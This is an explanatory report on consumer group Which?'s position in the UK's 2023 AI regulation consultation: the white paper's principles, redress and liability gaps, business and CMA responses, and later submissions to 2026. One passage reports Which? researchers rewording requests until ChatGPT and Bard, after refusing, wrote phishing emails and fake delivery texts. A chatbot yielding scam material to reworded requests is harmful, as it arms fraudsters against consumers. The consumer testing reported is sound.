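# Which?'s response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

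## What the 2023 white paper proposed and what it asked

Which? is a not-for-profit UK consumer organisation (the question mark is part of its name). In 2023 it responded to a government consultation on a white paper (a formal statement of policy proposals) about how the country should regulate artificial intelligence. AI was already changing what people bought and on what terms, and Which? wanted consumers to benefit from the technology and be protected from its harms.

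Which? began in 1957 in a garage in Bethnal Green, east London, where its staff tested kettles, according to *Who we are*, its page for job applicants. Its parent is a charity called the Consumers' Association. A trading subsidiary funds the charity through subscriptions, fees from firms that advertise a Which? endorsement, and commission from retailers, and the group does not rely on government money, according to the *Who we are* page on its main website. The charity's purposes include promoting compliance with consumer law. It is a private designated enforcer, so it may ask a court for an order against a trader who breaks consumer law, under a procedure that Hibbert, Chowdhury and Samuels (2025) describe in *Part 3 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Which? has pointed out that its powers are considerably more limited than those of the Competition and Markets Authority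 (CMA), the UK's main competition and consumer protection regulator.

Which? has warned of generative AI (AI that produces text and images) "turbo charging existing harms and creating new ones". In evidence to a parliamentary committee on AI governance, it singled out biased decisions and loss of privacy. Which?'s summary of its response to the white paper, *DSIT's "A pro-Innovation approach to AI" White Paper*, calls for a "robust regulatory approach" that protects consumers from current and future risks and upholds their rights.

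### How the framework was to work

The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March. The consultation ran for twelve weeks, until 21 June. DSIT explicitly invited views from consumer groups on the consultation's web page, *AI regulation* (2023), along with businesses, investors, regulators, academics and trade associations.

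At the centre of the proposal were five principles for anyone developing or using AI:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know how, when and why an AI system is in use, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
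- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of AI and clear lines of responsibility along the supply chain.
- Contestability and redress: "where appropriate", people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

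The government would issue the principles to existing regulators, with some initial guidance, in the first six months. Each regulator would then decide how the principles applied in its own field and publish guidance for the firms it oversaw, jointly with other regulators where a use of AI fell within more than one remit. The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop would be regulated more lightly than a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. It ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the existing expert regulators. It also did not expect to extend any existing regulator's remit.

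The white paper proposed a central function, a team inside government that would monitor the framework as a whole. Its planned work included keeping a register of AI risks across the economy, looking for risks that fell between regulators' remits, and regularly evaluating whether the framework was working. It would also identify where regulators lacked the powers or skills to apply the principles, which matters a good deal for consumers because the scheme depended on those powers and skills. The government accepted that an independent body might take over these tasks later. Some coordination already existed through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom, but the government thought the forum was not designed to do all of this work.

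At first the principles would have no legal force. The government feared that "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements" would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to changes in the technology. Some respondents to a July 2022 policy paper had already worried that nobody could enforce a non-statutory scheme, and some regulators doubted that they had a legal basis for taking the principles into account.

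The government responded to these worries by saying that it expected to put regulators under a statutory duty to have due regard to the principles, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". It would not introduce the duty if monitoring suggested that the voluntary arrangement worked well enough. The duty would require regulators to show that they had considered each principle, but a regulator could still comply if it concluded that its sector needed no action on, say, contestability. The duty would not change companies' obligations.

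### What this left a consumer to rely on

A company would not break the law merely by ignoring the principles. The government acknowledged in a footnote that a regulator enforcing a principle beyond its existing powers might face a legal challenge. Consumers' protection therefore depended on existing law, which the government called a "complex patchwork".

| What goes wrong | Existing law in 2023 | Main regulator |
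|---|---|---|
| A product or service that uses AI is faulty or not as described, or the seller misleads the buyer | Consumer Rights Act 2015; Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008 | CMA, with local trading standards services |
| A firm uses personal data unfairly, or breaks the rules on solely automated decisions | UK General Data Protection Regulation; Data Protection Act 2018 | ICO |
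| An AI system discriminates on grounds such as race, sex or disability | Equality Act 2010 | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| A product is unsafe | Product safety law, with specific rules for toys, electrical equipment and medical devices | Office for Product Safety and Standards; for medical devices, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
| A lender or insurer treats a customer unfairly | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000; the FCA's Handbook | FCA |

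These laws cover a fair amount of what AI systems do. For example, in *The Competition and Markets Authority’s response to government’s White Paper*, the CMA explained that consumer law could apply when a product built on a language model gives someone false information while they are making an economic decision, or when a recommendation looks objective but depends on who paid for it.

The laws that apply to AI also overlap. The government illustrated this with a fictional firm, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which wants to use an algorithm to set its premiums. Data protection law, equality law, general consumer law and financial services law could all apply to the price, and the firm delays its product because it cannot tell what compliance requires. The government's remedy was joint guidance from the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the FCA and others. The example describes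 the insurer's difficulty, but a customer who suspected that the price was unfair would face the same overlap with less information, and would first have to work out whether the problem was one of data protection, discrimination or financial conduct.

The government conceded that it was "not yet clear" whether consumer rights law would give the right level of protection for products and services that incorporate AI, or how far tort law, the law of civil wrongs, would make up any shortfall. A footnote gave a more concrete example from legal services, where regulators oversee only six reserved activities. An AI service that writes wills or contracts could therefore operate outside their oversight, although many customers would assume that they were buying a legal service.

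Enforcement was a further weak point. Relying on existing regulators works only if they can act, and the government's research had found gaps in AI expertise at many of them, largely because they were competing for a small pool of recruits. In 2023 the CMA also could not stop a firm from breaching consumer law without going to court. It gained the power to enforce that law directly only on 6 April 2025, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's briefing *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2025).

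### Trust and redress in the white paper

Consumers appear in the white paper mostly as people whose trust the AI industry needs. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, warned that without action, household consumers, public services and businesses would not trust the technology and would be nervous about adopting it. Increasing public trust was one of the framework's three objectives, alongside growth and the UK's standing as a leader in AI. The government reasoned that people who distrust AI will be reluctant to use it, which would reduce demand and hinder innovation. It therefore had to show that its framework dealt with the risks. Industry had also repeatedly told ministers that consumer trust was key to the success of innovative economies.

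This gave the government a reason to care about consumer protection, but a somewhat indirect one, since people may trust a product that is quietly overcharging them. The economic evidence also focused more on trust than on harm. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance*, which the government cited, included customer trust in its quantitative analysis, through the effect on AI spending and data sharing, but covered consumer harm only qualitatively. The UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* (2023) did give other grounds for acting, including information failure (where one side of a market lacks facts it needs), misaligned incentives, and equity.

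On redress, meaning a remedy such as a refund, compensation or a corrected decision, the government accepted that people should be able to contest outcomes where an AI system had harmed them or violated their existing rights. It expected regulators to clarify existing routes to redress, tell people where to complain, and encourage firms to offer accessible channels of their own, including informal ones. It also recognised that redress depends on transparency, because people need enough information about an AI system to enforce their rights. But it said its initial approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage".

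The government also left the law on liability unchanged. Several firms are often involved in supplying an AI product, including the model's developer, the firm that builds a service on it and the business that sells it, and it can be hard to say which should be liable for a harm. The government cited the example of an automated triage system that gives a patient wrong medical advice, where unclear liability could affect the patient's ability to get redress. But it judged that it was "too soon to make decisions about liability", and promised to consult experts and to intervene later if existing law allocated responsibility unfairly.

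The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for injured people, was disappointed that the government was not considering new rights or routes to redress, because claimants in product liability cases already often fail to win compensation. It feared that people hurt in the UK would have to bring complicated and costly claims against software developers abroad. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, hosted a discussion of the white paper in May 2023. According to one participant's account, Connected by Data's *Ada Lovelace Institute roundtable on the AI White Paper* (2023), some of those present thought the white paper ignored how badly redress already worked, with backlogs in the courts and underperforming ombudsman schemes. They also observed that the government was giving regulators new responsibilities without new substantive powers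 or clarity about resources. The concern about existing redress seems more basic than APIL's objection, since making existing routes clearer helps little if people can't get redress through them.

### The questions that mattered to consumers

DSIT asked 22 numbered questions, and ten more on legal responsibility, foundation models (large general-purpose models that other firms build on) and sandboxes (schemes that help firms bring new products to market under a regulator's supervision). The first four questions most directly concern consumers. Annex C of the white paper, which lists all the questions, words these four differently from the main text. A correction slip dated 4 July 2023 replaces the Annex C wording with that of the main text.

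| Question | Wording in Annex C | Wording in the correction slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether making organisations disclose their use of AI... | "would adequately ensure transparency" | "would improve transparency" |
| 2. Further steps on transparency | "What other transparency measures would be appropriate, if any?" | "other measures we could require of organisations to improve transparency for AI" |
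| 3. Whether people harmed by AI have adequate... | "current routes to contestability or redress" | "current routes to contest or get redress" |
| 4. How to improve... | "routes to contestability or redress" | "current routes to contest or seek redress" |

The correction to questions 3 and 4 only improves the English, but the correction to question 1 changes what a respondent is agreeing to. Someone who thinks a notice reading "you are talking to an AI" is useful but insufficient would disagree with the Annex C version and agree with the corrected one. The correction slip is dated thirteen days after the consultation closed. The Publishers Association's *White paper on AI regulation PA consultation response* (2023), dated 21 June, reproduces the Annex C wording of questions 3 and 4, so at least one respondent worked from the earlier text. Comparing answers to question 1 therefore requires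 checking which wording each respondent had.

In question 5, the white paper asked whether the five principles would cover the risks of AI "when implemented effectively", and in question 6 it asked what was missing from them. Question 5 assumed effective implementation, so a consumer group might think the principles well chosen but be unable to express doubts about enforcement in a yes-or-no answer on coverage.

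DSIT addressed enforcement more directly in question 7, asking whether a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles would "clarify and strengthen ..." while keeping the approach flexible. In question 8, it invited respondents to name a more effective statutory intervention. DSIT did not ask outright whether companies should have a legal duty to follow the principles, so question 8 was the most natural place to argue for one.

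The white paper later asked what else would help individuals and consumers to use AI with confidence (question 13) and whether existing law would allocate responsibility for AI fairly and effectively (question L2). Question 22 was for any flaws or gaps that the other questions had missed. The form did not encourage long answers. In the copy that the Publishers Association completed, question 3 has a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", plus "don't know", and question 4, on how to improve redress, asks for two or three sentences.

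## What Which? asked for

Which?'s full response to DSIT is a PDF that was not available to consult. In the summary on its web page, Which? welcomes the wider choice and personalisation that AI can bring and calls for robust regulation, but names no enforcement power, remedy or change in the law. Two submissions Which? made to other bodies at around the same time give a reasonable idea of its position, but they do not show what it told DSIT.

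Both submissions answered calls for evidence issued in October 2022, five months before the white paper. One call came from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was studying the governance of AI. The other came from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, which wanted views on AI in financial services. The government's July 2022 policy paper had already proposed principles without legal force, so Which? knew the general direction of policy when it replied.

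### Binding principles and clearer redress

Which? told the committee that cross-sector principles, including transparency and explainability, should be enforced on a "mandatory, not voluntary basis". This is its clearest disagreement with the white paper's later approach. The word "enforced" suggests that Which? wanted obligations on companies, and not only the duty on regulators that the government held in reserve, but its published summary does not specify whom the principles should bind.

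Which? also wanted regulators to make clear to businesses and consumers where people should seek redress and which organisations are responsible for providing it. The white paper partly addressed where to complain but did not settle liability.

Finally, Which? recommended a group of AI experts to advise regulators and keep regulation consistent between sectors. Such a group could supply expertise that regulators lacked, but it could not compel firms to do anything. In Public Law Project's *AI white paper consultation response* (2023), the legal charity and 29 other individuals and organisations went much further, calling for a specialist regulator to oversee AI as a whole and ensure that people could seek redress.

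Which?'s reply to the financial regulators, *Supervisory Authorities' discussion paper on AI and machine learning*, is more specific about harm. Which? feared that biased or inaccurate data would lead to wrong automated decisions about life-changing matters, and that personalised pricing could make some groups pay more without knowing it or exclude them altogether. It also feared that a lack of transparency would stop people from spotting and challenging unfair treatment, and that poorly coordinated regulation would lead businesses to apply the wrong protections.

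Which? therefore asked the regulators to make financial firms open about where and how they use algorithms to personalise prices, and about the data behind their AI, with regular checks for accuracy and bias. It wanted the FCA to have enough AI expertise and to enforce consumer protections where it found bad practice. It also wanted the financial regulators to consult the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) so that guidance to businesses was consistent. Which? was asking the FCA to use its considerable existing powers, not seeking new enforcement powers.

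Like the government, Which? connected consumer trust with innovation, arguing that both would flourish if regulation had the right protections built in.

### The evidence from consumers

Which? had already researched how people felt about automated decisions. Alpin's *Using AI to make decisions about consumers* describes an online community that Which? ran from 18 to 23 October 2021 with 22 people, chosen to include a range of backgrounds and internet habits. They read about the government's proposed data protection reforms, completed tasks on a different question each day and discussed one another's views.

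The participants could see the benefits of AI, and many liked algorithms that suggest music or television programmes. They were more worried about decisions with serious consequences, particularly when no human was involved. One said that people sometimes need a chance to explain what has happened in their lives. The group felt very strongly that they should keep the right to challenge AI decisions, and one participant thought that without that right, companies could simply blame mistakes on "system issues".

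A study of 22 people cannot show how common these views are, but it is some evidence of why people want a human to review a decision. The participants formed their views after reading material that Which? had selected. The government had suggested removing the right to challenge decisions made by computers alone. It dropped the idea after strong criticism from Which? and others, but its 2022 data protection bill still relaxed the rules on when firms could use AI for significant decisions.

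Which? published its best-known early test of generative AI after the white paper consultation had closed, so the result cannot have supported its submission. For *ChatGPT and Bard risk enabling new wave of convincing scams by fraudsters*, released shortly before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Which? researchers tried to get two chatbots to write scam messages. ChatGPT (the free version, 3.5) and Google's Bard both refused an explicit request for a phishing email, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money. When the researchers reworded the request, both wrote a convincing message in a payment company's name. They also produced fake parcel delivery texts.

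In March 2023 Which? surveyed 1,235 of its members online, and 54% said they looked for poor grammar and spelling to help identify scams. Fluent AI-written messages would make that check much less useful. But the survey covered Which? members rather than a sample of the public, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone would fall for the messages. Bard's email also included genuine security advice, and Which? accepted that this might prompt a recipient to check their account and find nothing wrong. The test showed that the safeguards were easy to get around. Google replied that it had policies against such use and had built guardrails into Bard, while OpenAI did not comment.

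### A customer who pays more for insurance

Suppose a woman buys car insurance online for £720. The insurer would charge another driver with the same car, mileage and claims record £560, because its algorithm treats her postcode and shopping habits as signs of higher risk. The figures are invented, but the practice is plausible. In its response to the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, Which? (2026) described the extent of price personalisation in insurance as already controversial.

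The customer sees only her own price and doesn't know that an algorithm set it or that someone else would pay less. Liberty (2023), the civil liberties organisation, told DSIT that people who do not know AI is in use cannot get meaningful recourse when they want to challenge the outcome. Which?'s request that firms disclose where and how they personalise prices would solve part of this problem. A notice might make her suspicious, but it would not tell her about the £560. Which? has since warned that when different people's prices cannot be compared, it will be impossible to detect whether individuals are suffering unfair bias.

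If she found out about the lower price, she would have to show that the difference was unlawful, and insurers are generally free to charge more for higher risks. She might have a case if the insurer held inaccurate data about her, or if her postcode stood in for her ethnicity and the insurer could not justify using it. She could ask for the personal data the insurer holds on her, but it would not show how the algorithm treats everyone else, which she would need for a discrimination claim. The regular scrutiny of data that Which? requested would give this work to people with access to the insurer's records. Which?'s summary does not specify who would do the checks or whether customers would see the results, and private findings would be of little use to her.

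She might instead contest the price as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation. But the article covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an extra £160 may not count. Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, regretted in its *ORG response to the DCMS policy paper* that the government planned no binding framework for automated decisions outside Article 22.

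She would also have to work out whom to complain to. A comparison site may have sold her the policy, and another company may have supplied the insurer with its algorithm or data. She would normally complain to the insurer and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but a complaint about her data could go to the ICO and a discrimination claim would go to court. Which? addressed this problem most directly when it asked regulators to say who owes redress and where to seek it. Consistent guidance would also help if it stopped these bodies from referring her to one another.

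Even then she might wait a long time. Which? reported in 2026 that the ICO was slow to deal with data protection complaints and that the ombudsman could take months to resolve a case. Which? wanted the FCA to have AI expertise and to act on bad practice. Enforcement could end the unfair pricing for every customer, but a fine would not refund her £160. The summary of requests that Which? published before the white paper does not cover the speed or cost of redress, and these may well decide whether she complains about a loss of this size.

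### New law or better enforcement

Most of these requests did not need an AI statute. The FCA can make binding rules for the firms it regulates, and in January 2022 it stopped home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. It could similarly require insurers to disclose personalised pricing. An advisory group, consistent guidance and more AI specialists would take money and cooperation. UK Finance's *AI Whitepaper* (2023) likewise favoured guidance for each sector over a general AI law.

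Regulators can also apply existing consumer law to new technology. The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains what the ordinary rules on prices, paid endorsements and refunds mean for businesses that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A retailer is subject to the same law whether its staff or its AI agent mishandles refunds.

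Mandatory principles would need legislation, because only Parliament could make them binding on companies across the whole economy. Liability may also need legislation. A regulator can tell a customer which firm is responsible only if the law assigns responsibility. The UKRI TAS Hub, a publicly funded research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, argued in *AI Regulation Proposals* that existing legal frameworks were not enough to do this. Its researchers also feared that separate regulators would interpret the principles differently and treat people unequally, and they wanted a statutory approach with rights and routes to redress.

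Binding principles might not have helped the insurance customer very much. Her insurer already has to comply with financial services, data protection and equality law, and the insurer would still hold the evidence if it had a further duty to be fair. A binding duty of transparency would help her more if it entitled her to an explanation of the price. Binding principles would probably most help people who buy from firms with no sector regulator, such as users of the AI will-writing services that the white paper mentioned in a footnote.

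Scam messages are a harder case for both approaches. Fraud is already a crime, and Which? cited a police estimate that over 70% of the fraud experienced by UK victims could have an international component. Fraudsters abroad are difficult to pursue and would ignore any principles, so protection would have to come from the companies whose chatbots, websites and payment systems the fraudsters use. In 2023 Which? asked the government to consider present-day harms at the summit as well as the long-term risks of the most advanced AI, but it did not propose a specific duty on those companies.

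In its general statement on generative AI, Which? commits itself to arguing for consumer rights and protections "to be in place and enforced", and it has not presented new rights and better enforcement as alternatives. The insurance example supports combining the two. Enforcement can help the woman in it a good deal without new law, but only if somebody detects the unfair price.

### What changed by 2026

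The UK still had no general AI statute or central AI regulator in 2026, according to *The use of artificial intelligence agents and compliance with consumer law*, a briefing by the law firm BTO. Which? continued to respond to consultations on narrower subjects. It contributed a short statement on AI adoption, *The AI Opportunities Action Plan*, in August 2024 and made three longer submissions in the winter of 2025–26.

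In December 2025 Which? (2025) responded to DSIT's proposal for an AI Growth Lab, where firms would try out AI products in live markets with some regulations temporarily relaxed. It responded to the Mills Review on 3 March 2026. A week later Which? (2026) replied to Ofcom about AI and telecoms customers.

| Subject | Requests in 2022–23 | Requests in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of AI principles | Mandatory across sectors | None; qualified support for the FCA's outcomes-based rules |
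| Redress | Regulators to say who owes it and where to seek it | Clear routes across sectors; financial firms to state that they are liable for fraudulent transactions by their AI agents |
| Expert advice | An advisory group to work with regulators | A statutory oversight committee for the Growth Lab |
| Personalised pricing | Firms to disclose where and how they use it | Warnings about harm, but no specific disclosure request |
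| Bias | Regular scrutiny of financial firms' data | No relaxation of anti-discrimination protections in the Growth Lab |
| Enforcement | FCA to have AI expertise and act on bad practice | FCA to consider whether it can intervene promptly |
| Coordination | Consistent guidance through the DRCF | FCA and Ofcom to coordinate with the ICO and CMA |

The most striking change is that Which? did not ask for mandatory principles, although these consultations were about particular schemes and sectors, so the omission does not prove that it had abandoned the idea. In its Mills Review response, Which? thought that detailed rules could become obsolete if AI developed faster than legislation. It found the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, "more sensible" because it applies whatever technology a firm uses. It also saw a drawback, as firms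 had complained that ombudsman decisions in consumers' favour rested on unclear FCA expectations. Which? suggested updating guidance more often, including issuing urgent guidance where harm had already arisen.

The Consumer Duty is legally binding, so this looks more like a change of method than a new tolerance for voluntary measures. In a separate response on product safety, Which? objected that the government's proposed framework moved "too far towards voluntary standards over regulation".

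Which?'s concerns about redress became more technical when it considered AI agents that shop or invest for people. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card provider jointly liable with the seller for many purchases. Which? warned that a bank might refuse a claim if an AI agent had acted as an intermediary between the customer and the seller. Banks must also reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a payment, but can refuse customers who were grossly negligent. Which? wanted guidance so that using an AI agent would not count against the victim. It cited UK Finance figures showing that consumers lost £144.4 million to investment scams in 2024 and got their money back in only 50% of cases, compared with 88% for all scams that trick people into making a payment.

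In response to the Growth Lab, Which? defended existing rules. DSIT had already promised that no pilot could suspend consumer rights or redress mechanisms. Which? wanted the same guarantee for data protection, privacy and anti-discrimination law, along with parliamentary scrutiny whenever the Lab relaxed a regulation. It called a sole focus on deregulation "a missed opportunity", because the pilots could also show where consumers needed new protections. Which? answered "No" when DSIT asked whether a successful pilot would justify a faster way to make changes permanent.

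Which? also focused on vulnerable customers. It pointed out that regulators define vulnerability differently, so a person whom one sector recognises as vulnerable may get no help in another. It suggested that financial firms might one day fall short of the Consumer Duty by not using AI that could reliably identify vulnerable customers, though it considered the technology unproven on a mass scale.

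Its views on transparency had become more qualified. Which? told the FCA that information about how a firm makes money from an AI tool is useful only if customers can find credible alternatives. Which? had found no evidence of AI-enabled personalised pricing in telecoms, but feared that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would embolden providers to try it, since the Act loosens the rules on automated decisions that do not involve sensitive data. Coordination between regulators was also unfinished. *AI Risks and Consumer Attitudes*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the DRCF was seeking views on how to manage AI's risks to consumers.

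Which? had more evidence by this time. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* put 40 consumer questions to each of six AI tools and found inaccurate, unclear and risky answers. *Ultra-realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams* showed two real and two AI-generated videos to a representative sample of 514 UK adults, and hundreds could not identify the fakes. Which? also found scam investment videos on YouTube featuring a fake prime minister. *Big Tech failing to protect millions* urged the government to get tough with the large technology companies.

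The telecoms evidence was more favourable to AI. BT reported that EE's chatbot resolved about 50% of the roughly 60,000 conversations it handled each week, while BT's average first-time resolution rate across all channels was 44% in 2024. Which? cautioned that the two figures measured slightly different things. It also cited a survey by the market research firm Mintel in which 82% of consumers preferred to speak to a human. Which? asked that providers tell customers when they are dealing with a language model and how to reach a member of staff.

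## How business bodies and the competition regulator answered

Which? wanted mandatory cross-sector principles, but most business bodies that responded to the white paper preferred voluntary ones, at least at first, and liked the plan to rely on existing regulators. They disagreed about whether Parliament should eventually legislate, how much companies should tell their customers about AI, and whether people harmed by it could already get redress.

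### UK Finance's case for existing rules

UK Finance, which represents more than 300 banking and finance firms, argued in its reply against a general AI law, mainly because the risk of an AI system depends on what a firm uses it for. A regulator that knows a sector can account for how that sector uses AI and the rules it already has, and can revise guidance more quickly than Parliament can amend an Act.

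Banks were also already subject to many relevant rules. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority had published extensive guidance on managing the risks of models, treating customers fairly and protecting vulnerable people, and the FCA had its Consumer Duty. UK Finance could not tell whether the government expected each regulator to write an "AI guidance book" on all five principles or to check that its existing rules dealt with AI. It wanted ministers to confirm that regulators only needed to check their rules and write new guidance where they found gaps.

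It gave an example of how extra guidance could cause trouble. The white paper suggested that regulators consider making firms justify AI decisions that significantly affect a person. Data protection law already had safeguards for such decisions where they involved personal data, so a sector regulator might contradict the ICO about the same legal requirement.

This argument is strong for banks but weaker for much of the economy. An online clothes shop, for example, has no equivalent of the Consumer Duty. UK Finance largely accepted this, since it thought that sectors without the FCA's complaint rules and the Financial Ombudsman Service might need stronger redress "in due course". Even the ombudsman would probably need more staff and training to deal with AI. UK Finance also noted that recruitment has no clear sector regulator, although AI can greatly affect who gets a job. It warned that incidents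 are less likely to be discovered where there is no regulator, so the government might wrongly conclude that regulated sectors were causing most of the harm.

UK Finance was cautious about the proposed duty to have due regard to the principles, though it agreed that the duty would probably strengthen them. Regulators can act only within the mandates that Parliament has given them, and UK Finance thought five additional objectives might dilute or confuse those mandates. It presumed that existing objectives would take priority, and wanted the government to work out the details before legislating. It cited the Equality Act, which puts a similar duty on public authorities but needed careful drafting and a schedule of exemptions. Like the government, it thought that a duty might be unnecessary.

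A duty that ranks below a regulator's main objectives could change very little. In oral evidence published in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute called the proposed duty "very minimalistic". He added that some regulators privately doubted it would affect their decisions. He wanted to strengthen it by making regulators report to Parliament against measurable objectives, whereas UK Finance preferred to wait and see.

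UK Finance raised the possibility of a "handbrake" power that would let ministers temporarily halt a use of AI that posed an extreme risk. It also shared Which?'s concern about scams. Regulators focus on the firms they oversee and may miss criminals who use AI against those firms and their customers, so UK Finance wanted the central function to monitor this risk with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

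### How much to tell customers

UK Finance supported the "spirit" of telling people about AI because it considered transparency vital to public trust, but opposed a new statutory obligation. It could see why a customer should not mistake a chatbot for a person. But banks use a lot of AI in back-office administration, and UK Finance doubted that customers wanted to hear about business optimisation software or how a bank makes high-level capital decisions. Too many notices could cause "notification fatigue". It also questioned why a notice should single out AI when the customer might mainly want to know that no human was involved.

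It thought data protection law, ICO guidance and sector rules already offered a more flexible solution. Regulators would still need to know about some back-office uses, which firms could report to them directly.

These are good reasons not to require a notice for every use of AI, but UK Finance chose easy examples. Customers also can't see an algorithm that sets the price of their car insurance, yet it directly affects what they pay. UK Finance recognised a similar difficulty when it discussed redress. It explained that a firm may use AI for broad analysis, and that the results may pass through several stages before they influence a decision about an individual, which makes the harm hard to identify. A narrower duty to disclose AI that materially affects a person's price or access to a service would avoid most of UK Finance's objections.

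The CBI (2023), which says it speaks for 170,000 businesses, including the members of nearly 150 trade associations, also opposed mandatory notification. It thought a general requirement would undermine the flexibility of the UK's approach. It pointed out that even the EU's stricter AI Act looked set to exempt some uses, such as research. It preferred requiring regulators to issue clear guidance on the principles.

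Other respondents wanted more disclosure. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. It is funded by the firm and more than 90 companies, but does not speak for any individual member. CIPL (2023) supported the government's framework, but thought it crucial that people know "at any point in time" that they are interacting with a generative AI tool and that AI generated the output. This would help someone talking to a chatbot, but it would help the insurance customer only if her insurer used generative AI to set the price.

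Publishers wanted still more disclosure. The Publishers Association's *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023) called disclosure of AI use "welcome but not sufficient in itself". The association also wanted to know which tools and versions a company used and where the tools' training data came from. ALPSP (2023), which represents learned and professional publishers, wanted clear labelling as a minimum, even where a company used AI only in its work processes. That is close to the back-office disclosure that UK Finance opposed.

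UK Finance answered the main-text wording of question 1, while both publishers' bodies answered the Annex C wording, which invites respondents to ask for more. This difference probably does not explain much of the disagreement, because the publishers had their own reasons for wanting to know what was in the training data.

### Where business divided on powers and redress

The CBI was firmer than UK Finance and recommended outright against the duty to have due regard. It argued that regulators already had strong mandates and that a legal duty could make them less agile as the technology changed. It proposed coordinating them through an AI Governance Hub with no enforcement powers or statutory basis.

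The CBI wanted well-resourced regulators, partly because overstretched ones are slow to approve new products, so it did not necessarily want more enforcement. It also welcomed the government's assurance that the principles would not create an extensive new set of rights for individuals. However, its position on liability was fairly close to that of Which?. It recognised that consumers often encounter AI only at the end of a long supply chain, with little idea who is liable, and it asked for central guidance on liability.

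techUK is the UK's largest technology trade association, with around 1,000 members, about two-thirds of them small and medium-sized businesses. In techUK's *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), published on the same day as the white paper, it welcomed the plan and urged the government to build up regulators' capacity. Katherine Holden, who led its work on AI, told the Lords committee in October 2023 that many regulators already had sufficient powers over large language models, though perhaps not the capacity to use them. She wanted an in-depth review of the risks before any "knee-jerk response" on new powers. When a peer asked how much money was needed, she agreed with a ballpark of tens of millions of pounds.

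Other witnesses at the same session were less confident about regulators' powers. The UK has more than 95 regulators, by Holden's count, and Birtwistle thought her description fitted perhaps five or six of them. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee that some regulators had limited powers to demand information and some had to rely on the courts for enforcement. If they were right, more staff would help the FCA or the ICO much more than a regulator that could not make a company hand over its records.

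The Institute of Directors, a membership body for company directors, made the clearest business case for legislation. Its expert advisory group on science and technology sent its views to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. Those views appear in the Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023). The advisers wanted both a dedicated AI regulator and clear law soon. They thought that a patchwork of regulators would confuse companies trying to comply, and that many companies would have to follow the EU's AI Act anyway because customers in the EU used their systems.

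The advisers also cited a 2022 survey of the institute's members in which 80% of boards had no process for auditing their use of AI and did not know what questions to ask. A company that doesn't check its AI is unlikely to notice if it is treating some customers unfairly.

The Publishers Association came closest to Which? on redress. It wanted regulators and ombudsmen to have more powers and resources, a review of gaps in the law, and new confidential ways to report and investigate harm from AI. It considered the duty to have due regard "not sufficient" and thought a cross-sector regulator or legislation might be necessary. It also wanted the central function to be able to compel AI companies to report on their data and how people used their products.

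The association's main interest was copyright. It believed AI developers had trained their systems on its members' work without permission, and it wanted redress for past infringement and licences in future. It also asked for clear routes to redress for consumers. A better-funded ombudsman could help consumers too, but payments for copied books would not. Which? also could not assume that publishers would keep campaigning once they had settled their own dispute.

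Publishers wanted strong remedies partly because they expected to bring claims against AI companies. Banks already had many rules to follow and expected any new ones to apply to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to the UK Consultation* (2023) is closer to the banks' position. The Chamber accepted more scrutiny of high-risk uses, but warned that excessive rules would burden small firms and could divert investment from the UK. It did not discuss how an injured person would get redress.

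### The CMA's support for a voluntary start

The CMA backed the government's decision to begin without legislation and agreed that ministers should monitor the results before moving to a statutory scheme. It thought that a duty to have due regard to the principles could make them more effective. But it noted that without additional duties on developers and other firms, regulators "cannot directly enforce the principles" and would have to rely on any existing laws that covered the same issues.

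The CMA identified a gap that mandatory principles would fill, which helps Which?'s case. The CMA also supported much of the consumer case on redress. It thought that clear ways to challenge a company, including routes that avoid long and costly court proceedings, deter bad conduct. Consumers find it hard to discipline firms by shopping elsewhere when they can't see how an algorithm works, so the CMA considered it essential that regulators have the resources and expertise to look for harm, and the powers to act on it.

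But the CMA did not ask for the new duties on companies. It looked instead to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which would strengthen its powers to enforce existing law. Because the CMA was about to gain these powers, its willingness to wait is only limited evidence that the voluntary scheme would work for regulators that were not.

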